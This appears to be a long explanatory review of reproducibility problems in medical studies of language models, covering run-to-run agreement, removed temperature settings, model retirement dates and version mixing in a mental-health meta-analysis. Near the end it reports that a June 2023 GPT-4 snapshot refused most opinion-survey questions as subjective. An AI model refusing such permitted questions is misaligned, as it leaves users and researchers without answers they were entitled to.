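P is the share of pairs of runs that gave the same label, and P_e is the share that would match if the labels were assigned at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If P_e were 0.4, a kappa of 0.89 would mean that about 7% of pairs differed.

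When the models returned only a label, GPT-5.2 was the most consistent (kappa 0.969) and Gemini 3 Flash the least (0.891). But the majority label from three runs was correct for 93% of trials with Gemini and 78.5% with GPT-5.2. Much of GPT-5.2's shortfall came from answering "unclear", which it did in 13.8% of runs. That answer was often defensible, because the annotators had consulted the full article when the abstract didn't settle the question. When the models also had to quote a supporting passage, Gemini's kappa fell to 0.829. Its quotations changed more than its labels did, so the same label could come with a different passage on another run.

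Other studies often report the share of cases on which all runs agreed. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 assessments. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a benchmark on kidney disease, full agreement over three runs ranged from 60% for DeepSeek R1 to 89% for Grok. The figures for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek R1 are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and full agreement is less likely over more runs. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one alternative otherwise, will agree with itself on 73% of cases over three runs but only 59% over five. Reporting the share of pairs of runs that agree avoids this dependence on the number of runs.

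Free-text answers need a different measure of agreement, because two replies can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same treatment. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose four scores in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They use "repeatability" for agreement between runs under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement across different conditions chosen in advance, here five ways of telling the model how to reason. For each, they compute one score from the meaning of the replies and one from the token probabilities.

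To compare meanings, a second model converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The semantic repeatability score is the average cosine similarity c over all pairs of runs, moved to a scale from 0 to 1:

S = (c + 1) / 2

Two replies with a cosine of 0 therefore still score 0.5, even though they have little in common, and a score of 0.9 indicates less similarity than it seems to. Two long explanations that share most of their reasoning but end in different diagnoses may also score as similar.

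The internal repeatability score uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the k most likely tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Score = 1 − H / log₂ k

with H averaged over all tokens and runs. For the discharge note with three possible answers, the score is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and 0.60 at 0.5. The score thus describes how undecided the model was at each step, rather than comparing one run with another. Closed models can also make it impossible to compute. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, left token probabilities out of their analysis because the three companies' APIs did not consistently supply comparable ones.

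Shyr and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and a very small open model, Llama 3.2-1B, 100 times on each combination of prompt and case, at a temperature of 0.5. The cases were 518 licensing-exam questions and 90 patients with rare diseases, and the runs produced 912,000 replies. For GPT-4 on the exam questions, they found no significant link between repeatability and correct diagnosis with four of the five prompts. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, GPT-4 was more often right on cases with higher internal repeatability. The small Llama model was the most consistent in meaning across prompts, but that is little reason to prefer its diagnoses.

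The lack of a link between consistency and accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because physicians had judged GPT-4's answers for an earlier study and did not grade these 100 runs. A case that GPT-4 got right once in the earlier study may be one that it gets right only half the time. The imaginary models A and B show that a model can have one property without the other, but we don't yet know how often this happens in practice.

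### How many runs a study needs

Published studies have used from one to 250 runs, and Jarrett and colleagues say they found no literature to guide their choice. The right number depends on what a team wants to know.

If it wants the model's average accuracy, extra runs help only up to a point. For N cases with R runs each, the standard error is

SE = √[(B + W/R) / N]

B is the variance between cases in p, the chance of a right answer, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance within a case. Model A's variance is entirely between cases, so with 100 cases its standard error stays at 4 points no matter how many times the team runs each case. Model B's variance is entirely within cases, so running each case five times reduces its standard error from 4 points to 1.8. In the emergency pilot, 250 runs made W/R negligible, but the number of cases, N, was still four. A team with a fixed budget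 will usually learn more about accuracy by adding new cases than by running the same ones a tenth time.

Finding out whether a particular answer is stable takes more runs. The middle column of this table gives the chance of seeing, at least once, an answer that the model produces 10% of the time. If all the runs agree, the last column gives the highest rate of deviating answers compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

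| Independent runs | Chance of catching a 10% answer | Deviation rate not ruled out by full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3% |

*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* analysed one reply per question, but recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times, ideally on different dates. Using different dates is good advice because it also detects changes on the provider's side. But if a model gave dangerous advice to one parent in ten, five runs would miss it 59% of the time.

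These figures suggest running every case three to five times, which is enough to estimate how often pairs of runs agree across a whole test set and to give the standard deviation that a second team needs for its comparison. For the few cases where a rare wrong answer could hurt somebody, 30 runs or more are worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* repeated eight questions 30 times on each of two papers, using GPT-5. On the first paper, six questions got the same answer every time, and the answers varied only on the other two.

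### Requests that now fail

All this work assumed that researchers could choose the temperature or deliberately keep the default. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page now lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed in API version 2026-10-21. An API version is a dated set of rules for requests and replies. Under this one, a request that includes any of the three settings returns an error. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected every value except the default. Anthropic advises leaving the settings out and steering the model through the prompt.

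Researchers who need temperature zero on a Claude model therefore have to combine an older API version with an older model. Sonnet 4.6 seems to still accept the setting. In its *Release notes* of 3 November 2026, Anthropic warns that the model's text may lack the company's watermark when a request sets a non-default temperature, a warning that would be pointless if such requests failed. On 23 November Anthropic announced that it would retire one of these older models, Claude Opus 4.5, which the Winterthur group had tested in two of its 2026 papers.

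OpenAI's GPT-5 has the same restriction. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* set the temperature to zero on most of its six models but could not adjust it on GPT-5. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* set the temperature to zero on GPT-4.1 but fixed the reasoning effort on GPT-5 instead. In comparisons like these, if GPT-5's answers vary more between runs than those of a model at temperature zero, the reason may be the settings rather than the model.

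Models that no longer accept a temperature setting still pick each token by a random draw, and the provider decides how. A team can no longer use them to produce a curve like the one from 2024, and a second team can't test whether a published result depends on the temperature. Prompting is only a partial substitute. An instruction to answer in one word leaves fewer places for two runs to diverge, but it doesn't make the decoder take the most probable word.

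Moving an old script to a new model can also cause failures that produce no error message. In 2024, Windisch and colleagues capped replies at ten tokens, which was ample for a single number. Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks before it answers, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to leave room for the thinking within the maximum reply length. With a cap of ten tokens, the reply could end before the number appears. A script that reads only the first part of the reply could also miss the number, because that part may now be a thinking block with no visible text. Either fault in the script could lead it to record an answer as missing.

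### What the effort setting does instead

Lowering the effort setting shortens a model's reasoning, which reduces waiting time and cost. It does not replace lowering the temperature, because the decoder still samples each token just as randomly.

Some researchers treat effort and temperature as near equivalents. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* describes GPT-5 as having no meaningful temperature setting, because the depth of its reasoning mainly governs how much its output varies. Depth probably does affect variation, but the direction is hard to predict. A longer chain of reasoning has more points at which two runs can diverge, but it also gives the model more chances to correct a mistake, so that different chains end in the same answer. The kidney-disease benchmark mentions long reasoning as a possible reason for DeepSeek R1's low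 agreement, but did not test it. The brain haemorrhage study used minimal effort because preliminary tests showed negligible differences in predictive accuracy between minimal and high effort, though similar accuracy is little evidence that individual predictions stayed the same.

A study should state the effort level even if it used the default, because the default can change between models. A request that omits the setting runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. A team that changes only the model name in such a script therefore also lowers the effort level, and may blame the new model for errors caused by less reasoning. Setting the level explicitly doesn't fully solve the problem, because according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels. The meaning of "high" thus depends on the model,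 unlike a temperature of 0.5, which always divides the scores by the same number.

### Is zero still good advice?

Some evidence supports setting the temperature to zero. *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* tested models on which proteins switch which genes on or off, first at default temperatures and then at zero. For one type of question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy was 47.2% with a spread of 1.0 point at the default, and 46.6% with a spread of 0.2 at zero. GPT-4o's spread fell from 1.3 points to 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed, and a second team would have had a much narrower range of results to match. In the emergency pilot, zero also gave the best diagnoses. For extracting facts that are stated in a text, zero has no measurable drawback and removes a source of noise.

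On another type of question in the same gene study, however, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 26.7% as its spread fell from 7.0 points to zero. Harada's safety audit of a model for lay self-triage (2026) found that near-deterministic decoding made the answers more reproducible, but the model still underrated warning symptoms. A reader who sees five identical answers may trust them too much.

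Low temperatures can also make a model's output unusable. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, smaller models often got stuck repeating the same characters at temperature zero, so the team used 0.6. The study that compared diagnoses across languages ran Llama 3.3 at 0.3 because lower values did not reliably produce coherent replies.

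Even at temperature zero, hosted models often give different outputs for the same prompt. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds, in which models accessed through an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally. Outside medicine, *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* found that randomness could account for up to 96% of the variance in results, and that analysing single runs would wrongly attribute some of that variance to the wording of the prompt.

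The advice works best for short extraction tasks on models that still accept the setting, provided the team also repeats its runs. It suits studies of how a product behaves in clinical use poorly, because the model will run at whatever temperature the product applies. The newest Claude models no longer accept the setting, so a methods section that reports "temperature 0" for one of them must contain a mistake.

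Disagreement between runs can help identify errors. In 2024 Windisch and colleagues suggested sending each abstract to a model at several temperatures and passing it to a human reviewer whenever the answers differed. For models that no longer accept a temperature, repeated requests at the default setting can serve the same purpose. However, this method catches only errors that vary between runs. In the risk-of-bias study, taking the majority of five runs had little effect on GPT-5-mini's performance, which suggests that it repeated many of its mistakes in every run.

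## A diagnosis study whose model versions were withdrawn

Although Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, researchers can still run its newest models at the default. Once a company retires a model, however, requests to it fail at any setting, and this can happen before a journal publishes a study of that model. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *JMIR AI* on 23 September, after Anthropic had retired one of the study's two Claude models in April and the other in June.

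### The same symptoms under 192 descriptions

McCalla and colleagues wanted to know whether a patient's race, gender or income changes a model's psychiatric diagnosis when the symptoms stay the same. They wrote short case descriptions, or vignettes, that each began with a header giving the patient's gender (two options), racial or ethnic group (four), age group (three), income level (two), level of English (two) and kind of place to live (two), which makes 192 combinations. The symptoms followed in one of three writing styles, each with a clear version that met the criteria for anorexia nervosa and an ambiguous one. Pairing every header with every version of the symptoms gave 192 × 3 × 2 = 1,152 vignettes.

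The two vignettes in each matched pair differed in only one item of the header. According to the paper, if a model diagnoses the two patients differently, the header caused the difference. This inference is too strong for a single pair, because a model may also give two different diagnoses when it receives the same vignette twice. Over hundreds of pairs, chance differences should roughly cancel out.

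The team sent every vignette once to each of ten configurations, a cheaper and a more capable model from each of five families. They instructed the models to give only the most likely diagnosis and limited replies to 50 tokens, or 2,000 for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The table shows how often each model diagnosed anorexia or depression in the ambiguous vignettes, and whether the team later tested it at temperature zero.

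| Model name in the request | Anorexia | Depression | Tested at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 25.2% | 54.3% | yes |
| gpt-4o | 17.6% | 40.8% | yes |
| deepseek-chat | 32.3% | 36.3% | yes |
| deepseek-reasoner | 17.7% | 45.9% | yes |
| llama-3.1-8b-instant | 25.2% | 62.2% | yes |
| llama-3.3-70b-versatile | 13.3% | 24.6% | yes |
| open-mistral-7b | 27.3% | 58.2% | yes |
| mistral-large-latest | 17.6% | 44.3% | yes |
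| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 45.6% | 28.5% | no |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | 12.9% | 42.0% | no |

On the clear vignettes, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time. On the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients with the same symptoms. The abstract's claim that Black patients were over six times more likely than White patients to get this diagnosis is based on an odds ratio. The share of Black patients diagnosed with depression was 2.5 times the share of White patients, which is still a very large difference for one word in a header. All ten configurations showed this difference, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 11.7.

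### Why 0.1, and how much it mattered

McCalla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 so that differences in diagnosis would come from the vignettes rather than random sampling. They avoided zero because several providers do not guarantee deterministic output at that setting. This is a weak reason, since a temperature of 0.1 does not remove variation from the provider's servers and adds a little sampling noise.

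The choice of temperature seems to have made little difference. The team ran 192 of the vignettes, half clear and half ambiguous, through the eight non-Claude configurations at both 0.0 and 0.1. The diagnoses matched in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs. The mean kappa was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.17. One configuration accounted for most of that spread. Its diagnoses matched on 95.8% of vignettes, but one diagnosis dominated its replies, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

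About 38 pairs differed. Because nearly every model always diagnosed anorexia in the clear cases, most of the 38 must have come from the 768 ambiguous pairs, where roughly one diagnosis in 20 changed. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with temperature, because two runs at 0.1 would also differ occasionally. The paper reports no such comparison, although the October run and the later one would allow it for these vignettes.

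The Claude models are missing from this check because Anthropic had retired both by the time the team ran it. McCalla and colleagues submitted the paper on 13 February 2026, and the journal accepted it on 6 August. According to Anthropic, the company announced six days after the submission that it would retire Claude 3 Haiku, and did so on 20 April. It retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June.

The team had already run the Claude models twice, because its first script, in October 2025, set their temperature wrongly. It noticed the error while preparing the manuscript and collected the Claude data again in February. If it had not noticed until July, it could not have corrected the error on the same endpoints.

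### What nobody can check now

Without the missing runs, readers cannot know whether the two Claude models would have given the same diagnoses at temperature zero. They probably would have in most cases, since the other eight models did, and Messina and Scotta found that Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its short answers exactly at that setting.

More importantly, a second team can no longer repeat the Claude runs at a temperature of 0.1 either. The two models gave the highest and lowest rates of anorexia in the study, 45.6% and 12.9%. Without them, the rates range from 13.3% to 32.3%. The paper's conclusion that the choice of model strongly affects the diagnosis therefore depends partly on two models that outsiders cannot retest.

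The finding about race is much safer, because it also appears in the eight other configurations. McCalla and colleagues put their vignettes, data and collection script on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so readers can redo the statistics. Anyone can also send the same vignettes to a current model to test whether the bias persists, but that would not verify the published Claude figures.

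More of the study's models are being withdrawn. OpenAI set 23 October 2026, a month after publication, as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, and will shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. The paper describes mistral-large-latest as the only endpoint without a fixed version, but gpt-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo are also aliases rather than fixed versions. A second team can run the Llama models on its own machines because Meta has published their weights.

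### From active to retired

Anthropic gives each model one of four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model receives no more updates and may be removed next. A deprecated model still works, but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, the model is retired. OpenAI now uses three states: active, deprecated and shutdown. It also publishes shutdown dates through its API, so a script can record a model's shutdown date when it collects the data.

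The two periods that matter to a researcher are how long a snapshot lasts and how much notice the company gives before withdrawing it. The table shows both, calculated from the companies' lists. Each snapshot's life is counted from the date in its name, which can be days or weeks before the public release, so the usable life may be slightly shorter.

| Snapshot | Retirement or shutdown | Life in days | Notice in days |
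|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 60 |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | 15 June 2026 | 397 | 62 |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | 447 | 60 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 92 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 92 |
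| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 504 | 182 |

Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year. The other Claude snapshots from 2025 in the table lasted, or will last, 13 to 15 months, about half as long as Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's snapshots last longer, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will have lasted little more than half as long as GPT-4o. *When the Model Retires* (2026) repeats estimates from deprecation trackers that lifetimes have fallen from 18 to 24 months to 6 to 12 months. Lifetimes have fallen, but none of the snapshots in the table lasted less than a year.

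Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter too. The company promises at least 60 days' notice. It gave 181 days for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3, but all five of its retirement announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62. It also names a date before which it will not retire each active model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, so a team that starts a study on this model in December can count on only two months' notice.

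OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its usual minimum, and gave no reason in its list of shutdowns. It will shut down GPT-4o mini on the same date in January. After that, nobody will be able to repeat Windisch's nine-temperature experiment or the emergency diagnosis pilot through OpenAI's standard API.

### Journals are slower than model retirements

Koli, Kulkarni and Shetty (2022), in *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance*, collected dates from 300 medical articles published before the pandemic. In journals indexed by PubMed, the main database of medical papers, authors took a median of 511 days from finishing a study to submitting it. The journals then took 131 days to accept it and 189 to publish it.

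The medians of 511 and 189 days add up to roughly 700 days, although medians do not add exactly. At this pace, a team that finished its tests on the date in Claude Opus 4.1's name would publish in July 2027, eleven months after the model's retirement. Tests of language models probably reach a journal faster than clinical studies, because nobody has to follow up patients. McCalla and colleagues submitted their paper about four months after their first data collection and published it almost a year after that collection. At that speed, a test of Opus 4.1 on its first day would have been published just as the model went offline. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* tested models in late 2023, was published in January 2025, and lists the delay among its limitations.

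Acceptance takes a median of 131 days, and Anthropic gives about 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model, so a model can be active when a paper is submitted and unavailable when a reviewer asks for another run.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often model retirement affects biomedical papers. They searched PubMed abstracts from 2022 to early 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The model was already retired at publication in only 2.9% of mentions, but the share was much higher for some models. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after its retirement.

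The 42% figure is already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues correctly listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date when they compiled their list, but OpenAI has since announced one. These two models account for 1,426 of the mentions. The share could rise to as much as 58%, depending on how many of those papers appeared within two years of the shutdown. The audit has the same problem, because the team used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to extract the model names.

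A larger audit, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026), examined 74,029 papers in language-processing research rather than medicine. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, a third of those 20,575 had used at least one model that its provider had since shut down. Many tested several models, so losing one did not necessarily make a paper impossible to repeat. In 1,348 papers, or 6.6% of the 20,575, all the closed models used had been shut down. Both shares have certainly grown since OpenAI's October shutdown date for GPT-4, a model that 6,513 of the papers mention.

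### The same model from another company

Cloud companies that resell closed models set their own retirement dates. Amazon still offered the eating-disorder study's two models through its Bedrock service after Anthropic had retired them. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 10 September 2026 as the end date for Claude 3 Haiku in most regions and 14 October for Claude Sonnet 4. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 23 August for Claude 3 Haiku.

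In the summer of 2026, McCalla and colleagues might have been able to run the missing check through another company, though not easily. Amazon Bedrock closes a model to new customers as soon as it schedules the model's end, existing customers can lose access after 15 days without use, and prices may rise in the last months. Google Cloud also restricted Claude 3 Haiku to existing customers. But in a few Bedrock regions, including Mumbai and Singapore, the model did not enter this closing phase until 10 October, so even a new customer could apparently still have used it there. Bedrock would have run the same snapshot on different servers, which would have left some uncertainty, but much less than having no results. By the end of November, Amazon's last announced date for the model had also passed.

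Cloud partners can also stop offering a model before its developer does. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date, and Google Cloud shut down Claude 3 Opus five months before Anthropic did. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. Readers therefore need the methods section to name the service as well as the snapshot so that they can find out how long the snapshot will be available.

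### Weights that only the company can run

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI mentions declining use of the older models and a wish to make it easier for developers to choose among the rest. These reasons are plausible, since a model that hardly anyone uses still occupies expensive chips, and researchers who want to repeat a study bring in little money.

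Anthropic acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". To limit the harm, it has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. The promise is valuable because deleted weights could not be recovered. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents a collection of texts written by language models, came too late to sample the original GPT-3 and describes it as "probably lost forever".

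But outside researchers can't repeat the study while the weights are only stored on Anthropic's servers, because they need to send the 1,152 vignettes to Claude 3 Haiku and read its replies. Anthropic could run the vignettes and publish the results, but it would then be checking a study that found its own model biased, and outsiders would have to trust its report. If the company made the model available again in a few years, it might run on newer chips and with different software. Researchers could still check whether Haiku diagnoses anorexia in about 46% of the ambiguous cases, though some individual diagnoses would probably change.

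Access after retirement solves most of the problem, and Anthropic has granted it for one model, Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paying users on its website and to those who request API access, which it intends to grant liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of the model's character, and it does not commit to doing the same for every other model. In some cases, OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but the customer must arrange this with OpenAI's sales team, which is unlikely to suit a small academic group.

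Published weights avoid this dependence, although researchers do not always use them. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, a 2026 study of Chinese medical licensing exams, researchers could not test DeepSeek-R1 on the newer exam because the official website no longer offered it. DeepSeek has published that model's weights, and Amazon plans to keep it on Bedrock until March 2027. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic tool for medical learners*, researchers wanted to repeat earlier findings on GPT-3.5, a closed model with no published weights that OpenAI had removed from its website. The API still offered several versions, but the earlier work did not state which one it had used.

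Dong and colleagues want authors who use a closed model to plan for its retirement when they publish. Such authors could release the raw outputs, name an open model as a substitute and report its results on the same task, or state that exact replication will become impossible. McCalla and colleagues kept every diagnosis word for word and also tested open models. Readers can use the saved outputs to recheck the paper's calculations, but not to find out how Claude would have answered a request the team never sent, such as the same vignettes at temperature zero.

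## A meta-analysis in which one name covered several models

A second team will notice if a company has retired a model, but may not notice if the same name now refers to a different model, because requests still work. The problem grows when reviewers combine studies that used the same name in different years. In October 2026, *JMIR AI* published a letter criticising one such review, along with the reviewers' reply.

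*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published since November 2022. Eight of them tested how well OpenAI's models screened for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk, and the review combined their results in a meta-analysis, separately for each model. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it clears.

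| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates pooled | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pooled sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.13 to 0.97 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.02 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.96 |
| Pooled specificity | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average across studies, while the prediction interval gives the range in which a new study's result should fall. For GPT-4's sensitivity, the prediction interval runs from 0.02 to 1.00, so in a new study GPT-4 could detect nearly every patient with the condition or almost none. Leung and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use.

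### The letter and the reply

In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) accepts that conclusion and the statistical method, but argues that the four GPT-4 estimates may come from several different models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the API later offered it as gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-1106-preview, followed by the GPT-4o releases. To show that snapshots differ, Zhang cites a fall from 84% to 51% on a prime-number test between March and June 2023, and smaller shifts on medical licensing questions. Studies that report only "ChatGPT" are even harder to match to a model, because OpenAI opened GPT-4o to free users in May 2024. Zhang therefore argues that the pooled estimate "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy".

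Zhang also objects to a sentence in the abstract that reports a higher pooled sensitivity for GPT-4 without saying that nobody had tested the difference. Zhang asks the reviewers to report the version and test date for each pooled study, check how much the studies without a version affect the result, and qualify that sentence. Where a study gives no version, Zhang suggests using its publication date, since a paper from September 2023 cannot have used a snapshot from that November. The date only rules out later snapshots, so a paper from 2026 could have used any of the earlier ones.

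In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree that "GPT-4" can refer to versions that behave differently. They point out that the interventions in a health review are rarely identical across studies, whether or not they involve language models. They also reject the claim that they ignored versions. An appendix to the review has a field for each study's evaluation date and gives exact snapshots for several studies. Where a study gave no date, they wrote "not explicitly reported" instead of guessing. They describe the pooled figure as an average over several closely related models, and the ranking of GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 as purely descriptive.

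Zhang was apparently wrong about the data extraction, but the review's methods section made that mistake easy, because it lists model name, model type and prompting approach but not version or date. The two sides now agree on the main point, that the pooled figure does not describe any single model. They have not settled how much the mixing of versions matters, and Johnson and colleagues did not report the additional analysis that Zhang requested.

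### What would settle it

Both sides refer to I², a standard measure of how much studies disagree:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q adds up the squared distances between the individual results and the pooled one, giving more weight to precise studies. If the studies differed only by sampling error, Q would be close to df, which is one less than the number of estimates. For GPT-4's sensitivity, Q is 35.12 and df is 3, so I² is 32.12 / 35.12, or 91%. Nearly all the disagreement between the four estimates is therefore beyond what sampling error would produce, but the formula doesn't identify the cause.

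Many things besides the model version could explain why the studies' results differ. The eight studies used birth stories, diaries, interview transcripts, hospital notes, questionnaires, live conversations and invented cases, and they defined the right answer in different ways. One of the eight shows that the prompt alone can have a large effect. In *GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment*, Lorenzoni, Velmovitsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to judge from interview transcripts whether people were depressed. With a one-line prompt, it found 6 of 56 depressed people, or 11%. With four example interviews added to the prompt, it found 42 of 54, or 78%, but specificity fell from 96% to 67%. With a longer prompt that included clinical context and the same examples, it found 30 of 54, or 56%. The study's contribution to a meta-analysis therefore depends heavily on which prompt's results the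 reviewers use.

Zhang's proposed check could not separate these causes. Leung and colleagues required at least four estimates for pooling, and GPT-4 has exactly four, so dropping one study would leave too few. Comparing the studies by snapshot would not help much either, because studies with different snapshots also used different patients and prompts.

One way to settle the question would be to send the cases from each pooled study, with their original prompts, to every GPT-4 snapshot and repeat each combination several times. If sensitivity changed by tens of percentage points between snapshots but little between runs, version mixing could explain much of the spread. If it changed by only a few points, the spread would have to come from the prompts, patients or definitions. GPT-4 reached its shutdown date in October, so researchers using OpenAI's API can now run only a similar test on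 GPT-4o, and only until January.

Researchers would have to test both models on the same patients to find out whether GPT-4 detects more cases than GPT-3.5. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* reports a similar comparison using multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-3.5 and repeated their answers more consistently. This supports ranking GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 for textbook knowledge, but detecting depression from an interview transcript is a different task.

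### From 84% to 51%

The prime-number result comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They sent the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
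| US medical licensing exam, correct (340 questions) | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Opinion survey, questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Program code accepted as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Yes or no given in exactly the requested form (200 texts) | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that the model had become less intelligent.

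Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes this. They gave the snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. They argue that neither snapshot was working out the answer and that each had a default guess, so a test made up entirely of primes made the March snapshot look accurate and the June snapshot look inaccurate.

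Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. The March snapshot got 70% of these composites right, which seems to contradict the critics. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the whole test, as the March snapshot did. The snapshot could therefore have reached its score without any harder arithmetic, though this doesn't prove that it worked that way.

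Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which it acquires in its long and expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. They found that behaviour had changed, but found no evidence of lost capability. The code results fit this view. The June snapshot solved more problems, but the automatic judge rejected its code because of the formatting marks around it.

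The distinction matters less for a meta-analysis than for a debate about whether GPT-4 had got worse. A screening study sends a fixed prompt and scores the reply, so it measures behaviour. In the last row of the table, the June snapshot wrote "[Yes]" where the March snapshot wrote "[yes]". A hospital script that accepted only lower case would have recorded a sharp drop in performance. The survey result may be even more relevant to psychiatry. The June snapshot refused to answer most opinion questions, often replying that they were subjective, and it might also refuse to judge somebody's mental state.

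Still, the prime-number test is an extreme example. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points on the medical exam, the closest of these tasks to clinical work. Lorenzoni and colleagues produced a much larger change with four examples, which raised sensitivity by 67 points. Version mixing probably contributes to the disagreement in the mental-health review, but these figures give little reason to think it is the main cause.

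### Telling an update from chance

Chen and colleagues used the opinion survey to check how much of the change came from random variation between runs. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed. Between two runs of the same snapshot, 2.8% differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance accounts for only a small part of the change.

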